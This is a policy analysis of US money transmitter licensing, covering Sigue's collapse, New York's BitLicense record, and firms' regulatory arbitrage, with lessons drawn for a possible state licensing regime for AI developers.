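Sigue was a remittance company in Sylmar, California, with licenses in 49 states. In 2008 it agreed to pay $15 million over weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering program. It stopped taking customers' money at the end of January 2024, when it could no longer pay what it owed. On March 22, regulators in 39 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia ordered it to stop transmitting money, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Order Sigue Corp. to Cease Money Transmission Activities*.

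By then Sigue owed about $4.9 million to customers in the places that joined the order, which did not include California or New York. In Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Sigue Corporation Consent Order* (2024), Sigue admitted that it had no free assets to cover the debt. California DFPI (2024), the state's financial regulator, counted 8,232 unpaid transactions worth just over $1.7 million, or about $200 each, which was probably not a small loss to the sender.

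In every state that required safe assets to be held against each dollar of customers' money, Sigue was breaking the rule, and it also fell short of the minimum net worth. Such a rule protects customers only if someone notices a shortfall in time. Sigue held enough licenses to be examined at least every 14 months on the schedule that officials had described to GAO. CSBS credits cooperation among several states with identifying Sigue's troubles, but the joint order came seven weeks after the company had stopped accepting money.

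The bonds protected customers better. According to California DFPI's *Order Regarding Voluntary Surrender of License #2062* (2025), Sigue had bonds of $7 million and $2 million in California alone, more than five times what it owed customers there. Oregon Division of Financial Regulation (2024) said the bond would cover every unpaid transaction in the state, and Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance's *Sigue Settlement* (2025) told customers they could claim full refunds.

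Customers had to ask for the money, though. CSBS said states would file claims for customers or help them do so, but the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Interim Consent Order Issued Against Sigue Corp* (2024) sent Georgians directly to the insurer. The State of Connecticut's *How to Submit a Claim Against the Following Bonds* described an online filing, a claim form that would arrive about two weeks later, then four to six weeks of review. That is a lot of work for someone owed $200, perhaps with little English. A year after the joint order, Washington State DFI (2025) was still urging customers to come forward. Nearly 500 people there had lost money, and not all had answered the state's letters. The March 2025 announcements cover who could claim, but not how much the insurers had paid.

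An insurer can also cancel a bond. In late February 2024, after Sigue had closed to new business, the insurer behind its Hawaii bond told the state that it would cancel the bond a month later (Hawaii Division of Financial Institutions, 2024). An insurer generally remains liable for debts from before the cancellation, so customers who were already waiting could probably still claim. If Sigue had kept operating in Hawaii, new customers would have had no bond to protect them.

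The final settlement did little to punish Sigue. The Alabama Securities Commission's *Settlement Agreement and Consent Order* (2025) sets a $1 million penalty, split equally among the states that signed, but Sigue pays nothing if it helps with the bond claims and keeps its website running for two years. Sigue's owner, Guillermo de la Viña, may not run another money transmitter without a regulator's approval.

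CSBS has cited the Sigue case as evidence that the states can act together, saying that their action required the company to return customers' money. But Sigue had no money to return, so the refunds depended on the insurers. The case supports a narrower claim, that bonds can fully repay customers when a transmitter fails owing several million dollars.

Bonds would protect a large transmitter's customers much less. In mid-2024 the ten largest providers of stored balances, such as digital wallets, held $57.5 billion for their customers, an average of $5.75 billion each. If all 49 licensing states required a $7 million bond, the total would cover about 6 percent of that average. Awrey reached the same conclusion about minimum bonds and net worth, and found that many states did not make transmitters hold the safe assets in trust, so customers might have to compete with other creditors in a bankruptcy.

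At that scale, customers' protection depends on the reserves. CSBS reports that in mid-2024 the industry owed customers $131 billion and held $200 billion in permissible investments, including $168 billion in cash, bank deposits and Treasury securities. These totals are reassuring about the industry, but they can hide one company in Sigue's position.

### Which burdens carry over to AI

The cost of the paperwork mostly does not rise with a company's revenue. Suppose Calder has revenue of $2 million a year and an AI developer has just reached $500 million, the point at which the state laws treat it as large. The table shows what each would pay for the same licenses as a share of one year's revenue.

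| Cost | Calder | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| $140,000 a year (Lo's estimate of upkeep) | 7% | 0.03% |
| $1 million once (GAO's low figure) | 50% | 0.2% |
| $30 million once (GAO's high figure) | 1,500% | 6% |

Calder could spend half a year's revenue on licensing before serving the whole country. A large AI developer would barely notice the cost at GAO's low figure, and at the high figure it would complain but pay. The cost of filing in many states is therefore a weak argument against licensing large AI developers, but a much stronger one against licensing a developer the size of Calder.

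Delay costs more than the licenses. Suppose the developer needs permission for a new model that should bring in $100 million a year, a fifth of its revenue. Each month of waiting costs it about $8 million in sales, eight times GAO's low figure for the licenses. Calder can open in Indiana while New York considers its application. An AI developer could also block users in a state that is slow to decide, but it would struggle to serve a national business with employees there, and a year's wait could outlast the model's commercial life.

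AI developers would also face conflicting duties, and spending more doesn't always resolve them. When states require different amounts of the same thing, a company can meet the strictest requirement everywhere. In October 2024, Texas set a condition for a whole company when it required Payward Interactive, part of the cryptocurrency business Kraken, to maintain $48 million in capital wherever it operated. The Morrison Cohen lawyers describe the same effect when a state bases its reserve requirement on a company's customers nationwide. AI developers are just as exposed, since a safety condition that California placed on a model would in practice apply to the version people use in Ohio.

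A developer cannot always satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. If one state required developers to publish the results of their tests for biological weapons knowledge, and another prohibited publishing anything that might help someone build such a weapon, a developer whose results might help could not obey both. Current state laws create no such conflict, partly because they leave most of the content to the developers. Licensing would make conflicts more likely because each state would set its own conditions.

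Repeated disclosure is a bigger problem for AI than for money transmission. Calder sends 49 agencies its business plan and its founders' fingerprints, and a leak would embarrass the company and harm a few people. An AI developer applying for a license might have to describe the weak points in its safeguards, the ways its model could help with an attack, and the security around the model's weights. Each agency that holds such a file gives spies another place to steal it from. If each agency independently had a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 3 percent with three agencies and 39 percent with 49.

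States could avoid much of that risk by sending examiners to read the documents on the developer's premises without taking copies. Developers in Illinois will be able to require the same of their auditors.

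## New York's BitLicense and its results

If Calder let its New York customers send bitcoin as well as dollars, it would need a BitLicense in addition to its money transmitter license. DFS introduced the BitLicense in 2015 as the first state license specifically for virtual currency. It is a closer precedent for AI than ordinary money transmission licensing because DFS wrote it for a new technology and then had to judge young companies when hardly any of its staff knew the field.

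### Why DFS wrote a separate license

DFS held hearings on virtual currency in January 2014. According to Arnold & Porter's *New York State Adopts "BitLicenses" and Comprehensive Rules for Virtual Currency Firms* (2015), Superintendent Benjamin Lawsky stressed the need for a stable marketplace. A month later Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, collapsed with hundreds of thousands of its customers' coins missing. Faisal Khan's *New York BitLicense*, a consultancy's guide, traces the license to that collapse. The hearings came first, so the collapse cannot explain why DFS took up the issue, but it probably helps explain why the rules on holding customers' coins are so strict.

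The older licensing law was also poorly suited to bitcoin. Treasury bills are safe backing for the dollars that Calder owes its customers, but poor backing for 1,000 bitcoins, whose price might double before the customers ask for them.

DFS published a proposal in July 2014, revised it, and issued the final rule on June 3, 2015. It wanted to protect consumers "without stifling beneficial innovation" (quoted in Hunton's *New York Becomes First State to Finalize Digital Currency Regulatory Framework, BitLicense*). Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted that it would do both. In *Comment on DFS-29-14-00015-RP* (2015), he called the evidence of net benefits weak and argued that DFS had not followed the state's own law on making regulations. DFS made some late concessions, such as exempting companies that already reported suspicious transactions to the federal government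 from reporting them again to DFS. But according to Manatt's *Virtual Currency Community Disappointed by Final BitLicense Regulation*, the industry had wanted much more.

### What Part 200 requires

The rule is Part 200 of title 23 of the state's regulations. According to *Virtual Currencies*, from the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), it covers anyone who does one of five things involving New York or its residents: transmitting virtual currency, holding it for others, buying and selling it as a customer business, exchanging it for customers, or issuing or controlling a virtual currency. Writing software does not count, and neither does a shop accepting bitcoin for its goods. A company with a trust charter under the state's banking law and DFS's approval to deal in virtual currency doesn't need a BitLicense.

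An applicant pays $5,000 and submits a long file that includes background reports on the main owners and officers, proof that the company has paid its New York taxes, and fingerprints and photographs of every employee who will have access to customers' funds. DFS then decides whether the company will operate "honestly, fairly, equitably, carefully, and efficiently" and in a way that commands the community's trust. The rule has no score or checklist that would let an applicant predict this judgment of its character and competence.

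DFS has the same discretion over capital requirements. Part 200 sets no minimum, so DFS decides how much each company needs after considering factors such as its debts, its trading volume and how quickly it could sell its assets. This suits an industry in which a small payment company and a large exchange face very different risks, but an applicant can't know how much money to raise until DFS tells it.

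The custody rule is much more precise. A company that owes its customers 1,000 bitcoins must hold 1,000 bitcoins. It may not lend them, pledge them or use them for itself, and it may move them only when the customer directs it to. It must also keep a dollar surety bond or trust account in an amount that DFS accepts.

Licensees must appoint a compliance officer, verify customers' identities and have an independent party test their anti-money-laundering program every year. They must run a cybersecurity program that can detect intrusions and recover from them, with a written policy that the board approves annually. They must also send DFS financial statements every quarter and audited ones every year, and DFS must examine each company at least once every two calendar years.

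A licensee also needs written approval from DFS before it offers a materially new product or materially changes an existing one, and before anyone takes control of it. Holding 10 percent of the voting stock presumptively counts as control. Under the RAISE Act, a private AI developer must disclose anyone who owns 5 percent of it but needs no permission to sell them the shares.

DFS has 120 days to decide on a change of control once it considers the application complete, but the rule sets no deadline for deciding on a new product.

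### From 22 applications to five licenses

Companies already doing business in New York had 45 days from the rule's effective date, until early August 2015, to apply. Those that applied in time could continue operating while DFS considered their applications. Companies that wanted to enter New York later had to wait for DFS approval before operating there, so a delay of the same length hurt them far more.

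DFS had received 22 applications by the deadline, according to *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015). The exchange Coinsetter said it had spent nearly $50,000 on its application, and Bitstamp put its cost at about $100,000, most of it presumably for lawyers. The fees on all 22 applications came to $110,000, which might have paid one examiner for a year.

DFS had promised to decide within 90 days, but the clock started only when the superintendent "deemed" an application complete, and the superintendent could extend it. Circle, a payments company, received the first license on September 22, 2015, about six weeks after the application deadline. DFS did not issue the fifth until May 2018, according to a list of approvals in CoinDesk's *Mga Tatanggap ng BitLicense* (2020).

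| Date | Applications and approvals |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | 22 applications |
| June 2016 | 26 applications received in total; two approved and two denied |
| May 2018 | Five licenses granted; outsiders estimated that about 15 applications were pending |
| July 2018 | Eight licenses granted |
| June 2020 | 25 companies approved, six of them through trust charters |
| January 2024 | 32 regulated companies |

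*Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018) described applicants' waits for a license. BitPay, a payments company, expected its license early in 2018, but the financial quarter ended before DFS had decided, and the company had to resubmit its paperwork. Coinsource, which ran bitcoin ATMs, received letters of up to five pages every other month or so asking for revisions. Its general counsel thought that no single request was unreasonable and that DFS staff were working very hard, but that there were too few of them. When Wieczner asked DFS how many applications it was reviewing, the press office told her to file a freedom of information request.

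BitPay got its license that July. Bitstamp had also expected approval soon, but according to Spark, a bitcoin software vendor, it waited until April 2019, about three years and eight months after the original deadline.

Japan licensed exchanges faster than New York did, issuing 16 licenses between April 2017, when licensing began, and the beginning of 2018. But it let existing exchanges operate while their applications were pending, and in January 2018 thieves took more than $500 million in virtual currency from one of them, Coincheck. Customers got their money back only because the company could afford to repay them. New York took a similar risk by letting some companies operate while their applications were pending, but it was luckier.

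Wieczner calculated that at the 2018 pace, DFS would not clear the remaining applications until 2027. But DFS sped up, approving three more companies within two months of the fifth license. The current number of companies on its list depends on whether the count includes trust charters and surrendered licenses. Spark puts total approvals since 2015 at roughly 33 to 40. They include Mastercard, licensed in May 2026, and the trading firm B2C2, which appeared on the list in November, according to PYMNTS's *B2C2 Secures New York BitLicense to Unlock Crypto Trading for Banks* (2026). Circle has added a New York trust charter (PYMNTS's *Circle Adds New York Trust Charter to Growing Slate of Licenses* (2026)).

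### Announced departures and measured effects

Roberts named ten companies that left New York around the deadline, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex. ShapeShift, another exchange, had left within days of the final rule. Almost all the companies published their reasons. Kraken said the license "comes at a price that exceeds the market opportunity" of serving New Yorkers.

These announcements are good evidence that the rule drove some companies out, since the companies left at the deadline and blamed the license, but much weaker evidence of how much New York lost. Some of the companies may have had few customers there, and Roberts points out that most of the best-funded bitcoin companies, including Coinbase and Circle, stayed. The loss could also be larger than the announcements suggest, because they leave out founders who never opened in New York because of the rule.

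New Yorkers also went without some services for reasons unrelated to the BitLicense. In May 2018 the trading app Robinhood offered virtual currency in only 15 states, so customers in most other states could not yet use the service either.

Measuring the effect would require comparing New York with similar states before and after 2015 on the number of exchanges serving residents, the fees they charged, and the investment local start-ups raised. The comparison would also have to account for the low price of bitcoin in 2015, which was a bad year for exchanges everywhere. Neither Roberts nor Wieczner makes that comparison. Without such a study, nobody can say whether the typical New Yorker paid more for the same service or just had fewer companies to choose from.

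In 2018, Kraken's chief executive, Jesse Powell, told the industry to set up in Wyoming instead of New York. In 2026, the two states agreed to coordinate their oversight of virtual currency businesses (PYMNTS's *New York and Wyoming Join Forces to Regulate Crypto Market* (2026)).

### The repairs, from 2020 on

DFS announced its first large set of changes on June 24, 2020, the license's fifth anniversary. Steptoe's *New York Publishes New Guidance and Proposed Changes to BitLicense* describes them as the most significant since the rule itself. They included answers to common questions about applying and a proposal to use conditional licenses more often.

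Part 200 had allowed conditional licenses from the start. DFS could approve a company that did not yet meet every requirement, examine it more closely, and let the license expire after two years unless DFS renewed it or lifted the conditions. Under the 2020 proposal, a newcomer seeking a conditional license would also sign an agreement with a company that already had a license or charter. This partner could supply services the newcomer had not yet built, such as safe storage or compliance systems. DFS also signed an agreement with the State University of New York to set up such a partner for companies run by students and alumni, according to Hunton's *New York Announces Five BitLicense Initiatives*.

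The best-known beneficiary of the conditional license was PayPal, which already had hundreds of millions of accounts. It received a conditional license in October 2020 with Paxos, a New York trust company, as its partner, and a full license in June 2022. PayPal was thus able to enter the market about 20 months earlier than it otherwise might have. But New Yorkers who bought cryptocurrency through PayPal depended on Paxos, and in 2025 Paxos agreed to pay DFS a $26.5 million penalty, partly for failing to monitor its business with the exchange Binance. Weaknesses at a partner company can affect every newcomer that relies on it.

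Coin listing was a narrower problem. Each new coin that an exchange wanted to offer could count as a material change, so the exchange might need DFS's approval each time. Under the 2020 guidance, a company could certify new coins itself once DFS had approved its policy for selecting them. CoinGeek's *BitLicense oversight criticized in New York comptroller report* describes another shortcut, for coins that DFS had already approved on at least three other platforms. Both shortcuts meant that DFS no longer had to review every coin separately for every company.

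DFS added funding and staff last. In April 2022 Governor Hochul signed a budget law that let DFS charge virtual currency companies for the cost of supervising them (Crowell & Moring, *New Law Gives NYDFS Authority to Make Virtual Currency Business Activities*, 2022). In January 2024 DFS Superintendent Harris told legislators that the virtual currency unit had grown from "a handful of employees" to more than 60 since she started just over two years earlier (Harris, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*, 2024). That was almost two people for each of the 32 regulated companies, but DFS took more than six years to begin building a team of that size.

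DFS first fined virtual currency companies during Harris's tenure, after it had added staff. It penalized Robinhood's crypto business and then Coinbase. Coinbase had let customers open accounts without sufficient background checks, according to a summary of the settlement by the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn. It paid $50 million and had to spend another $50 million on its own compliance. Harris reported collecting more than $140 million in penalties from the industry. That total appears to include the second $50 million, which Coinbase never paid to the state, because the fines DFS had announced by then add up to about $90 million.

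### The comptroller's audit

In an audit published in January 2024, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found "limited assurance" that DFS was overseeing the program properly. Two of the eight applicants his auditors sampled had not completed fingerprinting, according to CoinGeek. DFS had not always checked that applicants had paid their taxes or that licensees had filed all their financial reports. Licensees did not comply with all the department's cybersecurity rules. Financial examinations, due every two years, took place about three years apart.

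The auditors also found that one company received its license four years after submitting its assessment of money-laundering risks. Accounting Today's *NY comptroller criticizes regulator's crypto oversight prowess* reports that they were concerned DFS could approve companies based on outdated information.

Applicants waited years, yet the audit found that some reviews were incomplete. This undercuts the most natural defense of the delays, that DFS was slow because it was careful. Overload can cause both delays and incomplete reviews.

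DFS replied that the problems predated its current leaders and that it had identified many of them before the audit ended. It called the comment about limited assurance "unwarranted". The comptroller answered that several issues remained unfixed, according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024). Both accounts can be right, because the audit began in April 2022, when the new team had barely started. Harris's testimony three weeks after the report supports much of the auditors' account of the earlier years. She said she had inherited an underfunded department with decades-old technology and backlogs in every division.

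### Whether the license protected New Yorkers

The department's strongest evidence is FTX, whose American exchange had no BitLicense and did not serve New York. FTX was one of the largest exchanges in the world when it failed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Customers in other states waited more than two years for repayment, and the bankruptcy court valued their coins at November 2022 prices. When repayments began in early 2025, a bitcoin was worth more than five times as much.

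That protected New Yorkers, but it does not show that DFS could tell a bad company from a good one. New York also kept out Kraken, whose customers elsewhere were unharmed in 2022. A state that admits few companies will exclude most of those that fail along with most of the sound ones. The evidence would be stronger if DFS had examined FTX and refused it for reasons that later proved correct.

The license's effectiveness also depends on unlicensed companies staying out of New York. Celsius, which took deposits of virtual currency and paid interest on them, had no BitLicense when it collapsed in 2022. Attorney General Letitia James said in a lawsuit against its founder that more than 26,000 New Yorkers were among the victims.

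Gemini is the hardest case for DFS because DFS had granted the exchange a trust charter. In 2021 Gemini began offering Earn, a program in which customers lent their coins in return for interest. The borrower, Genesis Global Capital, had no license from DFS, though an affiliate had received the fifth BitLicense. Genesis Global Capital stopped repaying customers days after FTX failed. James later sued Gemini and Genesis, alleging that more than 230,000 people, at least 29,000 of them New Yorkers, had lost over $1 billion.

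Part 200's custody rule would probably not have prevented the failure of Gemini's Earn program even if Gemini had held a BitLicense. The custody rule bars a company from lending customers' coins for its own purposes but allows transfers that customers direct, and Earn customers had agreed to the loans. Product approval would have had a better chance of preventing it, because Part 200 lets DFS review how a new product would affect customers before it is sold. In February 2024, more than a year after the program closed, DFS found that Gemini had not properly vetted or monitored Genesis. It fined Gemini $37 million and had the company commit to returning at least $1.1 billion to Earn customers.

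Earn customers eventually recovered nearly all their coins in kind, whereas Celsius customers recovered only part of what they were owed. DFS's power over Gemini's charter gave the company a strong reason to help its customers. Rising virtual currency prices also helped by increasing the value of Genesis's remaining assets.

DFS has since tightened the rules on custody. In January 2023 it told licensees how to keep customers' coins separate from their own in case of insolvency (Schulte Roth & Zabel, *NYDFS Releases Guidance for BitLicensees and Limited Purpose Trust Companies*, 2023). A September 2025 update requires approval before a company passes customers' coins to another custodian, which must be subject to comparable regulation (Chambers, *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026*, 2026). These rules might not have stopped a lending program like Earn either, since it relied on loans, not storage.

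Critics and the department still disagree about the record. Erik Voorhees, who ran ShapeShift, called the license "an absolute failure" in 2018 because so few companies had one. Harris called her virtual currency unit "the gold standard" in 2024. They were mostly describing different periods. It is hard to argue that DFS was fast in the first three years or, given the audit, that it was thorough. Its staffing and fines since 2022 support a better opinion, but the Earn case shows that a well-staffed regulator can still miss a risky product at a company it supervises.

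### What the department's AI office can use

If a future law turned New York's registration of AI developers into licensing, DFS would again face the problems it had with the BitLicense in 2015, and its mistakes would be far more dangerous.

A useful deadline would run from the date the developer files its application. The BitLicense's 90-day deadline had little effect because DFS decided when the period began and could extend it. A law could give the licensing office 30 days to list what is missing from an application, then a fixed period to decide. It is harder to choose what should happen if the office misses the deadline. With automatic approval, a dangerous developer could get a license because the office was understaffed, while automatic refusal would reward the office for doing nothing. A third option is to let the developer ask a court to order the office to decide, without the court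 dictating the decision. This would work only if the deadline were firm enough for a judge to enforce.

Evidence also goes out of date while an application is delayed. A four-year-old risk assessment is of little use in judging a payments company, and safety tests of an AI model may be obsolete in months because the developer has changed or replaced the model. An office that cannot decide quickly would have to ask for new tests, as DFS asked BitPay for new paperwork, and might never reach a decision before those were out of date too.

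The RAISE Act avoids one of the early mistakes by charging large developers for the office's costs from the beginning. But the office's first full-time employee still arrived only weeks before registration opened. That may be enough staff to receive forms, but it would not be enough to judge whether a company can safely train a frontier model, and the people who could judge that are the ones AI developers pay most to hire. The legislature could delay any licensing requirement until the office has the specialists to review applications.

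Provisional permission needs more care in AI than in virtual currency. DFS can restrict and monitor a new company that holds a conditional license, which limits the damage when harm grows with the number of customers. An AI office could let a new developer offer its model to a limited group of users, or through an established company that monitors for misuse. But provisional permission should not cover publishing the model's weights, because no regulator can recall them once they are public. A limit on users also would not prevent harm that a model causes inside the laboratory before its release.

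Published standards would have helped BitLicense applicants as much as more staff at DFS would have. Applicants learned what DFS wanted through successive letters, and outsiders could not find out how many applications were pending. An AI office could publish what it expects of a developer, the number of applications waiting, and the reasons for each refusal, with security details removed. It would have to keep its safety test questions secret, or developers could train models to pass them. It could still state which dangers the tests cover and what result would lead to a refusal.

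An AI office could handle frequent updates the way DFS came to handle coin listings, by approving a developer's testing procedure and letting the company certify minor changes itself. The office would still review new models and large increases in ability. A developer might call a major change minor, so the office would need to check a sample of those decisions. DFS took five years to offer virtual currency companies a similar arrangement, and an AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

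## How firms avoid stricter regulators

Several virtual currency companies responded to the BitLicense by giving up their New York customers. Most companies would rather keep the customers and avoid the regulator, but a money transmitter can't do that by moving its head office. If Calder moved from Ohio to Montana, which doesn't require a money transmitter license, it would still need a license in nearly every other state where it has customers.

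Maine, for example, lets a transmitter decide whether an online customer is in Maine using the address the customer gives and its own account records. If a customer from Portland uses Calder's app while on vacation in Florida, the transfer still falls under Maine's rules. This makes the state whose residents would lose money if Calder failed responsible for regulating the transfer.

Some states' licensing laws had gaps until recently. Wicker and Carroll (2024) explain in *Wisconsin Adopts Model Money Transmission Modernization Act, Joining 19 Other States* that Wisconsin regulated only transmitters with a physical presence there until 2025. A company with only an app could therefore serve the state without a license. Massachusetts regulated only transfers abroad until January 2026, according to Stinson's *Massachusetts Adopts the Model Money Transmission Modernization Act, Joining 25 Other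 States*. Calder would have needed a license there, but an app for splitting restaurant bills would not have.

Companies that wanted less supervision mostly used other methods.

### Serving American customers from offshore

Binance opened in 2017 and quickly became the world's largest virtual currency exchange, with more customers in the United States than in any other country. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate exchange for them. According to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, it then worked to keep its biggest American traders on the main exchange. Staff helped them open new accounts in the names of offshore companies, and phoned others to encourage them to submit information suggesting they were outside the United States.

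Binance had not registered with FinCEN or set up an effective anti-money-laundering program. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission." He knew that identity checks would drive some customers away, and for years the exchange let people trade after giving only an email address.

Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. When it pleaded guilty in November 2023, it agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times that profit. The penalty made the strategy unprofitable, but it came six years after the exchange opened, and a company that expected a smaller fine or a lower chance of getting caught might have made the same choice. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

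### Choosing a favorable charter

A trust charter lets a company hold other people's assets for safekeeping. Some states exempt chartered trust companies from their money transmitter laws, so a charter from one state can sometimes replace licenses from several others.

Prime Trust, a Las Vegas company, received a Nevada trust license in January 2017. It held dollars and virtual currency for other businesses, including FTX and Binance's American exchange, and served customers across the country. Some states decided the Nevada license was not enough. The Idaho Department of Finance's *Agreement and Order* lists 26,015 transactions in Idaho, worth $31.5 million, that Prime Trust had handled without a license since 2019. The penalty was $25,000, the most Idaho law allowed and less than 0.1% of the money involved. Connecticut charged $10,000 plus $3,375 in back fees.

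While these states were reviewing Prime Trust's license applications, around December 2021, the firm discovered that it could not open some old wallets holding customers' virtual currency. According to Nevada's later court petition, described in *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm* (Kharif, 2023), it used other customers' money until March 2022 to buy replacement coins for people who wanted to withdraw. Prime Trust had applied for its Connecticut license on December 8, 2021, and the Connecticut Department of Banking's *Consent Order* is dated March 15, 2022. That order and Idaho's deal with the missing license and do not mention the wallets.

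Nevada ordered Prime Trust to stop taking deposits on June 21, 2023, and asked a court to put it into receivership five days later. By then the company owed customers $85.7 million in cash and had $2.9 million. Williams (2023) wrote in *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC* that the agency had been monitoring the company's solvency ahead of a possible sale. The company had probably been short of money for more than a year.

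A careless company can lose the keys to a wallet under any license, and these documents don't show that Prime Trust chose Nevada for lighter rules. But the case shows a weakness of relying on a single home regulator. Customers elsewhere depended on Nevada's examiners, and regulators in the other states found the licensing violation but apparently not the missing assets.

### Working through a partner bank

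Calder could also supply only the app and let a bank move the money. Many apps did this through Synapse, a software company that connected them with banks. The app dealt with the customer, the bank held the deposit in a pooled account, and Synapse recorded how much of the pool belonged to each person. The bank balance a customer saw in the app depended on the accuracy of Synapse's records.

The records were wrong, and by September 2023 both Synapse and its main bank, Evolve, knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than customers were owed, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025). Each company blamed the other for the shortfall. That autumn Synapse began moving many customers' money from Evolve to several other banks through a brokerage it owned, which made the money harder to trace.

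Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. On May 11 Evolve lost access to Synapse's account dashboard and froze every customer's account, and people who had their wages paid into these apps could not pay rent or buy food. The court-appointed trustee estimated the shortfall at $60 million to $90 million. Some customers waited more than eight months for the money the banks could find. Deposit insurance did not cover the loss, because it pays when a bank fails and the banks were still in business.

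The Consumer Federation of America (2024) blamed the crisis on the fact that no government agency had authority to supervise Synapse. Bank examiners could inspect Evolve but not Synapse, which kept Evolve's customer records. That is an advocacy group's view, and Evolve's examiners might have asked why the bank did not know whose money it held. Still, a state that licensed Synapse could have compared its books with the banks' in 2023, when both companies already knew about the gap.

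Licensing would also have required Synapse to have a bond. Sigue, the licensed remittance company that failed in 2024, was short of money too, but its insurers backed the claims. Synapse's customers had to wait for the CFPB to sue. The CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains that the settlement imposed a $1 penalty, which gave customers access to a federal victims' fund. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* reports an allocation that would cover between half and three quarters of the estimated shortfall.

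Regulators have since begun to consider more than whose name is on the account. Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) reports that some states now take the view that an app may need a license if it controls customers' money through a partner's pooled account. Synctera, which also connects apps with banks, registered as a money services business in 2026, according to This Week in Fintech.

### Using an exemption

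A company can operate openly without a license by arranging its contracts to fit an exemption. The 2021 model law for money transmission covers payroll processors, which collect wages from employers and pay them to workers. Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024) compared six states that had adopted the law and found that all but Missouri had exempted payroll processors. All six kept the exemption for companies that collect payments as the seller's agent, which would cover Calder's rent service.

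The payroll exemption is the riskier of the two. Calder's tenants would lose nothing if Calder failed, but a worker whose payroll company disappears goes unpaid and must get the wages from the employer, who has already paid the payroll company.

In September 2019 MyPayrollHR, a New York company that ran payrolls for about 4,000 employers, shut down after its owner, Michael Mann, diverted some $35 million meant for wages and taxes. Some workers had pay withdrawn from their bank accounts after it had been deposited. A federal judge later sentenced Mann to 12 years in prison for the fraud. New York did not license payroll companies at the time, so no examiner was responsible for looking for the fraud, though one might have missed it.

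### Why a regulator might choose weak rules

Companies can shop for a regulator only if some regulators offer easier terms. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) explains why bank regulators might do so even when all of them would be better off with strict rules. Each regulator cares about both the stability of its banking system and its banks' profits. Looser rules help its banks take business from foreign rivals, while other countries bear part of the resulting harm.

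Suppose Ohio and Indiana accept each other's licenses, and each state gets $10 million a year in benefits from its licensed firms when both have strict rules. If one state alone loosens its rules, it takes $5 million of business from the other, but its lax rules also cause $8 million in losses to customers. If the firms serve both states equally, half of those losses fall on customers in the other state. The table shows results in millions of dollars, with Ohio's first.

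| Ohio | Indiana | Half of the losses cross the border | All losses stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Lax | Strict | 11, 1 | 7, 5 |
| Strict | Lax | 1, 11 | 5, 7 |
| Lax | Lax | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

When half the losses cross the border, Ohio does better with lax rules whatever Indiana does. It gets $11 million instead of $10 million if Indiana is strict, and $2 million instead of $1 million if Indiana is lax. The same is true for Indiana, so both choose lax rules and each ends up with $2 million instead of $10 million. When all the losses stay at home, each state prefers strict rules whatever the other does. In general, a state gains from lax rules if the business it attracts exceeds the losses that fall on its own residents. Here that happens when less than 62.5 percent of the losses stay at home. Nevada has about 1 percent of the country's population, so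 if a firm it chartered had customers spread evenly across the country, its residents would bear about $80,000 of the $8 million in losses.

A single regulator for both states would count all the losses and choose strict rules, but it would also have to apply one standard in places with different needs. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez weigh this loss of flexibility against the gain. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia 2001), an earlier version of the work, predicts that a central regulator is more likely to emerge among countries that are similar and financially integrated.

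Maier (2017) reaches the opposite result with different assumptions. Several countries had set bank capital requirements above the international minimum, which is hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom. In Maier's model, a country's stricter rules push risk onto foreign taxpayers, and governments that care equally about banks, taxpayers and consumers choose higher standards than they would have set jointly. The outcome depends on what officials care about. If Ohio's officials ignored the $5 million of business in the table, they would never choose lax rules.

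Di Maggio and co-authors found that after a federal ruling freed national banks in the United States from state laws against predatory lending, those banks made many more mortgages with prepayment penalties or with balances that could grow over time. In counties where national banks had a strong presence before the ruling, other lenders also used these terms more, as far as state law allowed. This is good evidence that weak supervision of some firms changes the behavior of their competitors, but weaker evidence on whether regulators deliberately loosen rules to attract firms.

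### Europe's experience with mutual recognition

The European Union lets a payment company licensed in one member country operate in all the others, so Calder would apply only once. The rules are also largely the same across the EU, which should give Calder little reason to look for a more lenient regulator.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators, reviewed payment licensing in January 2023 and found that national authorities applied the same rules quite differently. They varied in how closely they examined an applicant's governance and internal controls, and in how much of the business they required to be in the country. Decisions took about half a year in some countries and far longer in others. The EBA warned of forum shopping, in which companies apply where the process seems lightest and then serve the whole EU from there.

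A similar problem arose with virtual currency, for which the EU introduced a common license at the end of 2024. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a review of how Malta had authorized one unnamed crypto company. The review found that Malta's regulator had adequate staff and expertise, but that it had granted the license while material issues were unresolved and only partly met ESMA's expectations for authorization.

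In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators asked that ESMA directly supervise the largest crypto companies, and the head of the French authority said France might refuse to honor licenses from other countries. Malta's regulator replied that central supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy and hurt Europe's competitiveness. That December the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise crypto companies across the EU.

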